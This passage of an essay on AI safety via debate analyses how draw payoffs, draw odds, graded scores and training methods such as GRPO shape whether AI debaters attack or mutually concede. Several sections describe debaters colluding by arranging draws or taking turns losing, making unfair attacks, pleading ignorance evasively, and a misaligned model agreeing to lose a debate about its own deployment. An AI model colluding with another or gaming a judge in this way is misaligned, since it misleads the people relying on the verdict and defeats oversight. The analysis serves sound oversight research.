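Risk aversion has a similar effect. Suppose each debater values a reward at its square root. A win is still worth 1 and a loss 0, but a draw, which guarantees each debater a reward of 0.5, is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. An even chance of winning or losing is worth only 0.5. The debaters' combined value is therefore about 1.41 for a draw and 1 for a decided debate. Two evenly matched debaters are both better off with a joint draw, even if attacking has no drawback of its own and the judge's rewards are perfectly balanced.

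To find the gain from attacking, replace d with 0.71 in the formula:

0.29q − 0.71r − c.

Risk aversion alone won't stop Alice from attacking if attacks never backfire and have no other downside, because she still gains from them. If they can backfire, q has to be at least about 2.4 times as large as r for her to benefit from attacking. At q = 0.2 and r = 0.1, a debater who cares only about the average reward gains 0.05 by attacking, while the risk-averse debater loses about 0.01.

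Forbidding draws and flipping a coin instead does help with these debaters, unlike with those who care only about their average reward. The coin flip gives each debater the same gamble as an evenly matched fight, with an average reward of 0.5, so they no longer have a guaranteed 0.5 to protect.

It isn't clear whether trained debaters would dislike risk. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, generally aims for the highest average reward, but a model might still have picked up some caution from the human writing it learned from. Irving and colleagues were more worried that a losing debater would gamble.

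### What a model can learn from draws

A debater in training isn't given q, r or c. It has to learn from its own debates whether attacking is worthwhile, and if they all end in draws, it has very little to learn from.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, shows the problem clearly. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the score for response i as

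(R_i − R̄) / (σ + ε),

where R_i is that response's reward, R̄ is the group's average, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards (a measure of how spread out they are) and ε is a constant, which is tiny in practice. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If every sampled debate about the kidney ends in a draw, every reward equals the average, every score is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the size of the update scales with the spread of the rewards, so the signal fades as draws take over.

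This happens at any draw value d. Lowering d from 1/2 to 1/3 reduces the reward for every drawn debate by the same amount, so the differences between their rewards are still zero. A new draw reward can change the debaters' behaviour only if some of the sampled debates end differently from the others.

Suppose Alice still attacks 1% of the time, and the trainer samples eight versions of her reply to Bob's concession. About 92% of these groups contain no attack, and nearly all the others contain one. If the attack doesn't change the verdict, the 0.06 penalty for attacking leaves seven rewards of 0.50 and one of 0.44. Ignoring ε, the attack's score is −√7, or about −2.65. If the attack wins, the rewards are seven of 0.50 and one of 0.94, and its score is about +2.65. A loss of 0.06 counts as much as a gain of 0.44 because the scores are divided by the group's standard deviation.

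So as long as attacks are rare, this method encourages them only if they succeed more than half the time. At q = 0.3, attacking would raise Alice's average reward by 0.09, but training would steer her away from it. The distortion comes from combining this formula with a small penalty for attacking. Without the penalty, an attack that changed nothing would score 0, and only successful attacks would count. A method that didn't divide by the spread would also avoid the problem.

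Some training methods drop uninformative groups. *NGRPO* (2025) describes DAPO, which discards a group of answers if all are right or all are wrong. A similar filter for debates would remove the kidney question from training once every debate on it ended in a draw. The debaters would then keep their habit of conceding unless training on other questions changed it.

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the draw rate changes as language models train against themselves on simple zero-sum games. When they trained four models on three fixed games, the models drew 7% to 13% of their games in the first 20 training steps and 25% to 31% in the last 20 of 200 steps. When the models instead trained on a large collection of games written by another AI, the draw rate never rose much above 15%. The researchers conclude that drifting into draws is a problem for a small, fixed set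 of games and that variety largely prevents it.

These figures are only limited evidence about debate. Two good players draw at noughts and crosses because each blocks the other's attacks, which is nearly the opposite of mutual concession. At least one model also kept improving on reasoning tests while its draw rate on the three games climbed to 25%, so learning can continue even when draws become common. Variety might also help less in debate. Adding factual questions would lower the overall draw rate, but debaters could learn to attack each other on those questions while still conceding on questions about values.

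A better formula can't recover the missing information either. Li and colleagues compare each reward with an estimate that draws partly on other games, so even a group of games that are all draws gets nonzero scores. But they point out that if every available move leads to the same result, those scores only add noise that averages to zero. In the kidney debate, some attacks might still win, but a model that has almost stopped attacking will rarely find them.

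The DeepMind researchers tried allowing draws in preliminary runs on mathematics. Both these debates and those with an untrained critic did about as well as, or worse than, a single model trained without a critic. A loss of signal may be part of the reason. The paper concludes that Bob has to train alongside Alice, which explains the poor results with an untrained critic better than it explains the results with draws.

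### Forgetting how to attack

Debaters could also lose the skill of attacking, even in a game without draws. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could occur in training. Both agents first learn to be honest, learning to point out flaws along the way. Once both are honest, they have no lies to expose, so they forget how to expose them. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

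When every debate has a winner, an opponent who loses to a liar has a reason to learn to attack again. Draws could weaken this incentive. Suppose Alice lies, Bob concedes as usual, and the judge calls a draw. The lie hasn't changed either debater's reward, so training doesn't push Alice to stop lying or Bob to challenge her, and the lying can continue indefinitely.

A common remedy is to have the model play against older versions of itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two forms. In fictitious self-play, the agent faces an even mixture of all its past versions, which prevents cycles but wastes many games on weak opponents. Prioritised fictitious self-play reduces the waste by choosing opponents according to how likely the agent is to beat them. Irving and colleagues say that a pool of past opponents isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary, since the first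 version of AlphaGo used one and later versions didn't. For debaters that have drifted into conceding, a pool would help only if it included versions from before the drift.

The DeepMind researchers looked for cycles by pitting Alice and Bob against each other's slightly earlier and later versions. Alice improved steadily for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%, then both levelled off with no clear cycling. This is mildly reassuring, but the versions they compared were only 5% of the training run apart, so they could have missed a slower cycle. Bob's reward also depended on attacking in every debate, so he kept practising his attacks. Debaters who could draw by conceding wouldn't have to keep practising.

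### When the debaters agree before the debate starts

A lack of attacks isn't always a bad sign, because the threat of an attack can be enough to keep a debater honest. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studies a model in which the threat alone has this effect.

Several AI agents know the true answer to a question, but a human doesn't. The agents answer in turn, and each one sees the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer without a debate, and a lottery picks the winner. If they disagree, each agent presents one piece of evidence for its own answer in each of T rounds. The human then chooses one of the proposed answers, and if several agents gave it, a lottery among them picks the winner.

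The human starts with some belief about which answer is likely. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of the true one. A positive λ means the truth is easier to support. The human ignores that the agents chose their evidence to win. Each agent gets 1 for being picked as the winner, plus ε if the human ends up with the right answer. A positive ε is a mild form of altruism, and a negative one means the agent would rather the human were wrong.

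Sornwanee's theorems cover questions with two possible answers. For two agents, they require λ to be between −1/2 and 1/2, ε to be between −1/4 and 1/4, and the debate to be long enough for λ to outweigh the human's initial belief. Both agents give the true answer when they are slightly malicious (λ positive, ε negative) and the false answer when they are slightly altruistic (λ negative, ε positive).

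The proof for two agents is short. Suppose λ > 0, so that the true answer would win a contested debate. If the first agent tells the truth, the second gets 1/2 + ε by agreeing and only ε by disagreeing and losing. If the first agent lies, the second gets 1 + ε by telling the truth and 1/2 by going along with the lie. Since ε > −1/4, the second agent does better by telling the truth in both cases. The first agent can foresee this, so it expects to lose a contested debate and get ε if it lies, but to get 1/2 + ε if it tells the truth. Both agents therefore tell the truth.

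If λ < 0 instead, the false answer would win. The second agent then lies whatever the first has said. If the first has told the truth, the second gets 1 by lying and 1/2 + ε by agreeing. If the first has lied, the second gets 1/2 by agreeing and nothing by telling the truth. The first agent therefore lies too, because it gets 1/2 by lying and nothing by telling the truth.

The theorem is correct, but with two agents, the outcome depends only on the sign of λ. The sign of ε, the agents' goodwill towards the human, doesn't matter as long as ε is small. The sign of ε does matter when the number of agents is odd, because debates can't split evenly and there is no tie for λ to break. For example, three agents with a slightly negative ε would all lie.

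In either case the human hears two agents agree and sees no debate. Each agent averages 1/2 from the lottery, as it would from a draw at d = 1/2. The human can't tell from their agreement whether they are telling the truth, because that depends on which answer would have won a debate.

The condition on length is also harder to meet when the evidence is weak. If the human starts 80% confident in the false answer, the true answer needs 14 rounds to overtake it at λ = 0.1 and 139 rounds at λ = 0.01. In a shorter debate the human's initial favourite would win, so both agents would name it from the start.

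The kidney question has no agreed true answer, so ε times the human's accuracy has no clear meaning. With two agents, though, ε could be zero without changing the result, and λ can then stand for how much easier it is to persuade this judge of one answer than of the other. If it is easier to argue for years of life, Alice and Bob both open with the 25-year-old, as they might when a judge who favours the young has to name a winner. Neither can say that the choice is open, because the model allows only two answers and no draw. If both answers are equally easy to argue for, which may be the best description of an open moral question, λ is zero and the theorems don't apply.

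## Proposals: unequal payoffs for a draw

Mutual concession remains stable when a safe draw has the same payoff as an even fight and attacking has a downside. One remedy is to lower the draw's payoff for both debaters or count the draw as a win for one of them.

Researchers argued about a simpler version of this choice in July 2020, after Abram Demski (2020) asked in *How should AI debate be judged?* what instructions a judge should follow. Much of the discussion was about what should happen when both debaters give the same answer.

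### When both debaters give the same answer

Demski worried about debates in which Alice answers first and Bob must give a different answer. If Alice has already taken the best answer, Bob must defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will trust Alice before she has argued.

He illustrated the problem with an invented debate about the sum of a list of numbers too long for the judge to add up. The first AI says 92. The second says 91 and gives sums for the two halves of the list, 50 and 41, which it is willing to break down further. The judge already trusts the first AI, and details would only give its opponent something to attack, so the first AI refuses to break down its total and wins.

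Kovařík suggested having both debaters answer at once, or at least letting Bob repeat Alice's answer, with identical answers counting as a draw by default. Bob then never has to defend an answer he thinks is worse. Kovařík admitted that this gives a poor training signal but thought it might have better equilibria. Demski agreed about the signal and thought the problem was serious, because both debaters are the same neural network and may give the same answer most of the time, even early in training when the answer is still bad.

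Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed that the judge pick the answer that seems more likely to be true and flip a coin if it's too close to call. She expected both debaters to answer honestly in equilibrium. Demski objected that the debaters would again learn nothing when their answers were identical. He had understood debate to settle ties in favour of player 1, so player 2 has to look for something else to say. He wasn't satisfied with that rule either, because if player 1 has already found the best answer, player 2's best option is a plausible lie, and the judge again has reason to trust whoever answered first.

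Kosoy replied that a tie gives a reward of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, which wouldn't stop a learning algorithm from exploring strategies that might score higher. This is true only while the model still explores, since GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of identical rewards. Kosoy did accept that debaters who agree have no incentive to look for flaws in each other's answer.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on DeepMind's mathematics experiment, thought the problem was easier to solve. He suggested that when the answers match, the trainer could discard them and sample new ones, or move to another question. If the answers almost always match, he argued, training is probably finished. Demski disagreed with this last point, because a trainer that skips the questions on which the copies agree never corrects their shared mistakes. Shah replied that standard techniques could probably solve this,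 such as a bonus for varied answers that the trainer gradually removes. Demski agreed that some version of this would likely work.

In the kidney debate, Shah's bonus would ensure that each patient sometimes has an advocate, but the two advocates could still concede to each other. A bonus for varied arguments as well as varied answers might preserve a few attacks, and training could then show whether any of them succeed.

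Kosoy also proposed favouring one side without telling the judge which. The scheme uses four AIs. A1 and A2 each write an answer, and then B1 and B2 debate them. A coin flip that only A1 and A2 can see makes one of them the proponent. After the debate, the judge states the probability p₁ that A1's answer is correct and the probability p₂ that A2's is. If A1 is the proponent, it receives p₁ and A2 receives −p₁. If A2 is the proponent, it receives p₂ and A1 receives −p₂. B1 receives p₁ − p₂, and B2 receives p₂ − p₁.

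Suppose both writers give the same answer and the judge gives it a 90% chance of being right. The proponent gets 0.9 and the other writer gets −0.9, so the other writer has a strong reason to look for a rival answer that would lower the proponent's payoff. The judge can't favour the proponent's answer because she doesn't know which one it is. Kosoy assumes that B1 and B2 can inspect each other's internal workings but not the writers', so they can't prove to her which answer is the proponent's. Demski had pointed out a weakness in a similar plan, which is that an answer might look like something chosen only as an alternative to a better one.

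That weakness matters less in the kidney example, since both answers are reasonable. The bigger problem is in the second half of the scheme, where B1 and B2 both get 0 if the judge puts 50% on each patient, whether they argued hard or said nothing. The debaters can therefore still concede, even though the writers have a reason to disagree.

### Making a draw worth less to both debaters

A more direct remedy is to set the draw value d below 1/2. Football leagues that award three points for a win and one for a draw use d = 1/3.

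Alice's gain from attacking an opponent who has conceded was q(1 − d) − r·d − c, where q is the chance that the attack wins, r the chance that it backfires and c its cost. At q = 0.1, r = 0 and c = 0.06, attacking lost her 0.01 when d was 1/2. At d = 1/3 the gain is

0.1 × 2/3 − 0.06 ≈ +0.007,

so each debater now does slightly better by attacking, and mutual concession is no longer stable. In general, attacking pays when

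d < (q − c) / (q + r),

which is 0.4 in this example. If attacks also backfire 5% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.27. If q is smaller than c, no draw value from 0 upwards is low enough. The designer would have to make a draw worse than a loss, and then a debater who expected a draw would rather lose.

Choosing d is hard because q, r and c differ from question to question and nobody knows them in advance. Even a well-chosen d won't make a model that has stopped attacking start again.

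This result seems to contradict Kovařík's argument in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, where penalising an inconclusive debate made a debater hide a real flaw. The two cases differ in what happens if the debater stays silent. Kovařík's debater still has a good chance of winning, whereas pointing out the flaw might confuse the judge and cause a draw. If Alice stays silent about the kidney, the debate is drawn. Lowering d therefore makes silence more attractive to Kovařík's debater and less attractive to Alice. Moral debates surely contain both situations, so the same penalty would bring out some objections and suppress others.

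### Bad attacks and arranged wins

A penalty on draws also rewards attacks that are more likely to fail than to succeed. Suppose Alice could accuse Bob of not caring whether young people die. The accusation is unfair, and it has a 10% chance of winning her the debate and a 15% chance of losing it, with no other cost. At d = 1/2, it changes her expected reward by

0.1 × 1/2 − 0.15 × 1/2 = −0.025,

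so she keeps it to herself. At d = 1/3 it changes by

0.1 × 2/3 − 0.15 × 1/3 ≈ +0.017,

so she makes it. At this draw value, a free attack is worthwhile unless it is at least twice as likely to backfire as to succeed. The judge hears more argument, but she can't assume that the extra arguments are good ones.

The other cost appears when the same debaters meet repeatedly. Assume that 40% of their honest debates end in draws and that each wins half of the rest. At d = 1/3, each averages

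0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.43.

If the two debaters take turns losing on purpose, each averages 1/2. Suppose a share p of honest debates would be drawn, and a draw gives each debater d. Taking turns then gains each debater p(1/2 − d) per debate, so the gain is largest on questions where a draw would most often be the honest verdict. At p = 0.9, the gain rises from 0.07 to 0.15.

An arranged win is also worse for the hospital than an arranged draw. After a draw, the hospital at least knows that it has no answer. In an arranged win, Bob defends the older patient weakly, Alice refutes him, and the hospital receives a clear recommendation that depends only on whose turn it was to lose. Copies of one model could decide who loses by something as simple as who speaks first.

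This arrangement is harder to sustain than an agreed draw, however, because one debater gets nothing now. Let m again be the chance that the pair meet for another debate, and suppose a single betrayal ends the arrangement. The debater whose turn it is to lose gets 0 now, then 1, then 0, and so on, for an expected total of m/(1 − m²). A debater who breaks the arrangement gets at most 1 now and 0.43 in each later debate, or 1 + 0.43m/(1 − m). Keeping to it is worthwhile only if m is at least about 0.92, which means an average run of about twelve debates, compared with five for the agreed draw at d = 0.6.

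Ordinary training should also discourage collusion. In their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers argue that debate training starts with models that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude, then trains them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". A debater that throws a debate is penalised for that debate, even if its partner would have returned the favour later. The researchers are much less confident about using debate to supervise models that may already be misaligned, which they think could easily collude. Such models wouldn't need a draw penalty to motivate them. BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* gives the example of two models debating whether a lab should deploy them internally, where the one arguing against deployment could agree to lose.

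### Giving one side draw odds

A designer can count every draw as a win for one named side instead of penalising both debaters. Chess players call this draw odds, and Armageddon games use it to guarantee a winner. If Bob has draw odds in the kidney debate, he receives 1 for a win or a draw, and Alice receives 1 only if she wins. Their rewards add to 1 after every verdict, so the game is constant-sum.

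The formula for attacking still applies when each debater has a separate draw value, here 0 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Alice gains q − c by attacking, because a draw and a loss are equally bad for her. Bob's gain is −r − c, which is never positive, because turning a draw into a win gives him nothing and he loses a full point if the attack backfires.

| Attack on a conceding opponent | Gain at d = 1/2 | Gain at d = 1/3 | Gain for the side without the odds | Gain for the side with the odds |
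|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1, r = 0, c = 0.06 | −0.01 | +0.007 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| q = 0.1, r = 0.15, c = 0 | −0.025 | +0.017 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| q = 0.05, r = 0, c = 0.06 | −0.035 | −0.027 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

Draw odds thus give one debater a strong incentive to attack, but they encourage unfair attacks as well as fair ones. Alice's unfair accusation is now worth 0.10 to her, six times as much as at d = 1/3, and would be worth the same if she were certain to lose whenever it didn't win her the debate.

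Bob's incentives are the greater concern. It's now enough for him if the judge can't decide, even if he hasn't shown that the kidney should go to the older patient, so he gains from anything that makes the question look unanswerable. He can raise complications, dispute the meaning of "fair", or answer each of Alice's points with one that seems to cancel it. Like the first AI in Demski's debate about sums, he also has good reason to say as little as possible about his own view. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied to Demski that this shouldn't work, because a debater who justifies a claim should beat one who neither justifies nor challenges. That answer depends on the judge being willing to declare a winner, and draw odds reward Bob whenever she isn't.

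In some debates, it is fine for a debater to win by showing that a question can't be settled. Irving and colleagues describe a debate in which Alice claims that a board game is too long to decide within 100 moves. She and Bob play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has proved her wrong. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play. Alice effectively has draw odds, meaning that a draw counts as a win for her, and she earns that win by surviving a serious attempt to beat her.

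The judge can tell from the rules of the game when Bob has won. She has no such rule for deciding when somebody has settled how many years of life are worth five years of waiting, so a debater with the odds could survive by being evasive. Irving and colleagues worry about a similar problem. Debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, and they say developers could only partly measure whether this was happening. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance in almost every debate. They would find it harder to notice an unjustified plea that the opponent couldn't defeat, or a confident answer that should have been a plea of ignorance.

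### Swapping sides over two debates

Draw odds are unfair to Alice if Bob always has them. The obvious solution is to hold two debates and give each debater the odds once. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest removing any advantage from speaking first by having the debaters play twice in opposite positions, with the judge deciding who did better overall. Either way, the judge has to take in twice as much.

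How she scores the pair matters. If each debate has its own reward of 1, then Alice still gains q − c by attacking when Bob has the odds, which is +0.04 at q = 0.1 and c = 0.06. But suppose the judge gives one reward of 1 for the pair and splits it if they finish level. If Alice and Bob concede throughout, each wins the debate in which he or she has the odds, and each receives 1/2. A successful attack now raises Alice's reward only from 1/2 to 1, so the attack is worth

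0.1 × 1/2 − 0.06 = −0.01,

exactly as it was in a single debate at d = 1/2. The draw has come back at the level of the pair.

Separate rewards also have a weakness if debaters are penalized for attacking. The debater without draw odds gains 0.04 by attacking and takes 0.10 from the opponent, and the other 0.06 goes to neither of them. Two debaters who keep alternating sides could therefore agree not to attack. Each gives up 0.04 in one debate to avoid losing 0.10 in the next, which is worthwhile if the chance of another debate is at least 0.4. With a draw value of 0.6, that chance would have to be at least 0.8. If attacks carry no penalty, the gain and the loss are both 0.10 and the debaters have nothing to gain by agreeing, as must be the case in a constant-sum game. A designer who uses draw odds with alternating sides should therefore avoid length penalties, or add each debater's penalty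 to the other's reward.

The designer must also decide whether the odds move between the patients or only between the debaters. If Alice and Bob swap patients while the odds stay with the 25-year-old's side, the contest is fair to Alice and Bob, but the younger patient has an advantage in both debates. If the odds move from one patient to the other, the hospital can learn from the two results together. If neither challenger can refute the case for the patient favoured by default, the hospital has fairly good evidence of an honest draw. If only the younger patient's side succeeds as challenger, the results favour the younger patient. If both challengers succeed, the judge is probably favouring whoever attacks.

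### Who gets the kidney by default?

If the hospital follows the verdict of a single debate with draw odds, the odds place a burden of proof on the side without them. Suppose that side succeeds 10% of the time. In 1,000 similar cases with the same arguments, the younger patients would receive about 900 kidneys if their side had the odds and about 100 if the other side did.

So somebody has to decide which patient gets the kidney when the debate settles nothing. One could argue for the older patient, because the waiting list is the existing rule and anyone who wants an exception should justify it. One could equally argue that the hospital should save as many years of life as possible unless there is a good reason not to. Bob and Alice were supposed to debate these positions, so the designer who assigns the odds has mostly answered the moral question before they begin, perhaps without noticing.

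Competitive policy debate, an American school and college format, has a burden of this kind. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitor, explains that the affirmative team has to prove its proposition. If the judge finds the two cases equally good, the affirmative hasn't done so and the negative should win. Debaters call this advantage "presumption".

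The format compensates the affirmative by giving it both the first speech and the last. Each of the four speakers gives a long speech to set out arguments and later a shorter rebuttal, which may not introduce new arguments. A designer could borrow this for AI debate by letting the challenger, the debater without draw odds, speak last. This would raise the challenger's chance of success because its final objection would get no reply, and the ban on new arguments would stop it from saving its best argument until nobody could answer it.

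Presumption is easier to justify in policy debate than in the kidney case, because a policy debate is only a game and is usually about whether to change an existing state of affairs, which can serve as the default. The kidney belongs to neither patient yet. Rewording the proposition from "the younger patient should get it" to "the older patient should get it" would shift the burden to the other side without changing the facts of the case. Human debate is also a doubtful model. A former competitor who now works on AI debate replied to the post that the most competitive formats have degenerated into argumentative games, in which teams often don't debate the announced topic at all.

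An imbalance can arise even if nobody assigns one. The DeepMind researchers note that Bob, their critic, writes his critique after reading Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive whatever he says. In practice, it has to be overwhelmingly convincing. They partly approve, because the solution is the only thing they keep after training and they want it to withstand the strongest attack. They were less happy with how Bob used his advantage. His critiques pointed out specific mistakes, but he also wrote in bold and capitals and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution because of a "catastrophic" flaw. It may be sensible to be this strict with whoever proposes an answer in mathematics, but in the kidney debate both debaters propose one.

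The hospital can avoid some of this by applying draw odds only to the debaters' rewards. The judge still reports a draw as a draw, and the hospital then holds a lottery. But the designer must also assign the sides. If Alice and Bob could choose their answers and one patient's side had draw odds, both would learn to name that patient, as they might with a biased judge. Users would then receive the designer's default as though it were the debate's conclusion. To prevent this, the draw odds would have to alternate between the patients throughout training.

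### Graded scores

A judge who gives scores doesn't have to choose between a win and a draw. Irving and colleagues consider a scale on which Alice gets a score a from −1 to 1 and Bob gets −a. The debaters still have no joint interest in any particular score on this scale.

Its main purpose is to discourage gambling by a debater who is behind. A Go player in that position may start a large and unwise fight, because a heavy defeat costs no more than a narrow one. Suppose Alice is heading for a score of −0.4. She could make a misleading claim that has a 20% chance of lifting her to +0.2 and an 80% chance of sinking her to −0.8. If only winning counts, the claim raises her chance of winning from 0 to 20%, so she makes it. If the score counts, it lowers her expected score from −0.4 to

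0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.6,

and she doesn't.

Graded scores could also weaken the incentive for mutual concession. Suppose Alice can't refute Bob's view but can show that, under it, a person whose doctor referred him late would wait longer for no good reason. If the judge can only declare a win, a loss or a draw, this is still a draw, and Alice loses 0.06 by making the argument. With graded scores, the judge might move the score from 0 to 0.2 in her favour. That is worth 0.1 on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so Alice gains 0.04 after the 0.06 deduction. Most good moral arguments probably weaken a view without refuting it, and a rule with only three verdicts gives debaters no credit for that.

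The mathematics experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used graded rewards of this kind, with the judge's eight votes divided between the debaters. This may be partly why Bob kept attacking solutions he had little chance of defeating.

Meaningful scores are hard to get. Irving and colleagues also want them for an equivalent of komi, the 6.5 points that the second player in Go receives to make up for moving second. They say it's unclear how to ask human judges for such scores, though many noisy yes-or-no verdicts could serve the same purpose. On the kidney question, eight votes from one AI model would mostly measure how consistent that model is, while eight votes from eight people would measure which values those people hold. Neither would measure how strong the arguments were, and a debater could raise the score by appealing to whichever value is more popular on the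 panel.

Kosoy's rule for two debaters, which gives one p₁ − p₂ and the other p₂ − p₁, is also a graded score. Each debater gets 0 whether the judge thinks both answers are 50% likely to be right or only 5% likely. This is unavoidable in a zero-sum game, since the rewards can measure only the difference between the debaters. Two debaters who concede everything will still score 0 each, and they will keep conceding if the average attack shifts the judge by less than the attacker loses by making it.

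### What contest models find about effort

Economists have studied a related problem, in which contestants decide how hard to work instead of whether to attack. In *Prizes and incentives*, Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983) consider an employer who can see each worker's output, which depends on effort and luck, but not the effort itself. In a contest between two workers, the one who produces more gets a higher salary, and each works harder until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the extra effort.

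They find that the employer can usually improve on this simple contest by ranking one worker above the other only if their outputs differ by more than some gap. Narrower results then count, in effect, as draws. A small calculation shows how requiring a gap can help, even though it makes winning harder.

Suppose both workers try equally hard, and luck makes the difference in their output follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 units. If the difference is less than 2 units, each gets the average of the two salaries. About 16% of contests then end in a draw, which reduces the workers' risk. Extra effort can now turn a loss into a draw or a draw into a win, and each change is worth half the difference in salary. Results fall near each of these two boundaries only about 2% less often than they fall near zero, the boundary between losing and winning in a contest without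 draws. The incentive to work is therefore only about 2% weaker.

With a gap of 20 units, about 95% of contests are drawn and the incentive is about 86% weaker. A judge who calls the kidney debate a draw unless one side has plainly refuted the other is using a very wide gap. On this model, draws are harmless or even useful if the judge reserves them for nearly level debates, but harmful if she also uses them when one side argued noticeably better but didn't prove its case.

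Another of Nalebuff and Stiglitz's results is that punishing the worst performer motivates people better than rewarding the best one. This doesn't support draw penalties, because the result holds for contests with many people and a single punished loser, whereas a draw penalty falls on both of two debaters. They also find that contests can make people abandon their natural caution and use riskier methods. Those methods may be more profitable when workers use them, but a debater who takes more risks may do so by lying.

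Cohen and Sela (2007), in *Contests with Ties*, reach stricter conclusions about draws. They study two-player contests in which neither player gets their effort back, whether or not they win. They find that a designer who wants to maximize total effort shouldn't set the prize for a tie above one-third of the prize for winning. If each player receives that prize in a tie, this means a draw value of at most 1/3. This upper limit doesn't show that 1/3 is the best value.

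The two papers differ partly because they assume different goals. Nalebuff and Stiglitz's employer must consider the workers' welfare, so sparing them risk counts as a benefit, while Cohen and Sela's designer wants only effort. In some later models the mere possibility of a tie reduces total effort, but in others, where only the winner pays for effort, it can increase it. A debate judge wants accuracy, which neither paper measures. Alice might put effort into checking the survival tables or into writing insults, and a contest model would count both.

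Cohen and Sela also advise designers to allow unlimited tie-breaks, so that the contest continues until somebody wins. This might be good advice for a mathematical debate, because one more round could expose the error. But if years of life and years of waiting can't be ranked against each other, more rounds won't help. Alice and Bob would continue until one of them made a mistake or the judge lost patience, and the kidney would go to the patient whose advocate lasted longer.

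## Proposals: requiring an attempted refutation before a draw

A draw penalty or draw odds can make debaters attack more often, but someone who sees only a draw verdict can't tell whether they did. A more direct remedy is to allow a draw only after each debater has made a real attempt to refute the other. The 2018 proposal has a similar rule for debaters who plead ignorance.

### Arguing for ignorance

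Irving and colleagues expect some questions to be too hard for debate, either because the debaters don't know the answer or because explaining it would take too long. They want the judge to reward a debater for admitting this only if the debater also successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise debaters could earn the reward by claiming ignorance on any question.

In the holiday debate, when Alice argues that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, Bob can't defeat her just by saying that Bali has nicer beaches. Alice will mention Alaska's glaciers, and if the judge can't compare glaciers with beaches, the deadlock remains.

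Bob needs an advantage of Bali that the judge can compare with every advantage of Alaska. Taken literally, this is a very demanding test. If the judge can't compare glaciers with anything Bali offers, the glaciers alone block Bob. His best reply is therefore to attack Alaska's advantages. If Alice relies on Alaska's pleasant summers but the user is travelling in February, Bob can point that out, and the remaining advantages may all favour Bali.

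The same approach can work for the kidney. Suppose Bob argues that the choice is open because years of life and years of waiting can't be measured on a common scale. Alice might find that a second kidney is due next week and suits only the 60-year-old. If the younger patient gets today's kidney, the older one waits one more week and both get transplants. This settles the choice without Alice having to say how many years of life a year of waiting is worth. If she searches hard and finds nothing like this, the judge has some reason to accept Bob's argument.

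Irving and colleagues also illustrate the idea with two small games in which some lines of play last three moves but the debaters may play only two. In the first, the attacker can settle the question by choosing a short line, so the plea of ignorance fails even though nobody has explored the longer lines. In the second, the attacker can avoid the long line only by making a bad move, so the plea succeeds. So a debater who pleads ignorance must show that the answer depends on the part nobody can settle.

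### "Unresolved" as a third answer

A designer could build this requirement into the debate by allowing three answers: "the younger patient", "the older patient" and "unresolved", meaning that neither patient's claim outweighs the other's. The judge can no longer declare a draw. If Bob defends "unresolved" and Alice defends the younger patient, one receives 1 and the other 0, so the game is constant-sum.

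Conceding now costs Alice much more. If she grants that a reasonable person could choose either patient, she has granted Bob's answer and gets 0 instead of 1/2. An attack with a 10% chance of success and a cost of 0.06 is worth

0.1 − 0.06 = +0.04

to her, whereas it lost her 0.01 when she could have had a safe draw.

Alice would gain the same 0.04 if Bob had draw odds, but then Bob could defend the older patient vaguely and win whenever the judge was undecided. Here he has to claim openly that the case can't be settled, and he loses if he doesn't support that claim. This burden can be too heavy, because a judge who isn't convinced by either debater must rule for the younger patient. The designer could check for this by holding a second debate between "unresolved" and the older patient. If "unresolved" loses both debates, the two verdicts contradict each other. If it wins both, the hospital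 has fairly good evidence that the choice is open.

However, both debaters may choose "unresolved", and the judge then rewards whoever argued better. Suppose "unresolved" beats either patient's case 60% of the time with this judge. A debater who expects the opponent to choose "unresolved" has a 50% chance of winning by choosing it too, but only a 40% chance by defending a patient. Both will choose it, and the judge will hear only arguments that the question is open. "Unresolved" may win 60% of the time because the question really is open, or only because this judge is easily persuaded that moral questions are open.

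When both debaters give the same answer, the designer could require one of them to attack it. But Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their own answers so that training wouldn't reward fooling the judge. A debater who thinks the question is open but is required to argue otherwise can win only by persuading the judge of something it thinks is false.

### The 2019 rules for conceding and challenging

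Barnes and colleagues made debaters respond to specific objections in their physics debates. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round has five steps:

1. Both debaters argue for their side at the same time, using two to four supporting claims. Each debater has 250 characters for the whole argument.
2. Both debaters raise objections to each other's arguments, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They can object to a particular claim or to how the claims fit together.
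3. Each debater either concedes an objection, which adds it to the debater's own argument, or challenges it.
4. If a debater has challenged an objection, a new round begins about that objection, and whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate. If there are several, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose one, which makes the test harder.
5. If the debaters have conceded every objection, or have reached the maximum number of rounds, the judge decides whether the latest claim is better with or without the objection to it. The researchers call this arbitration.

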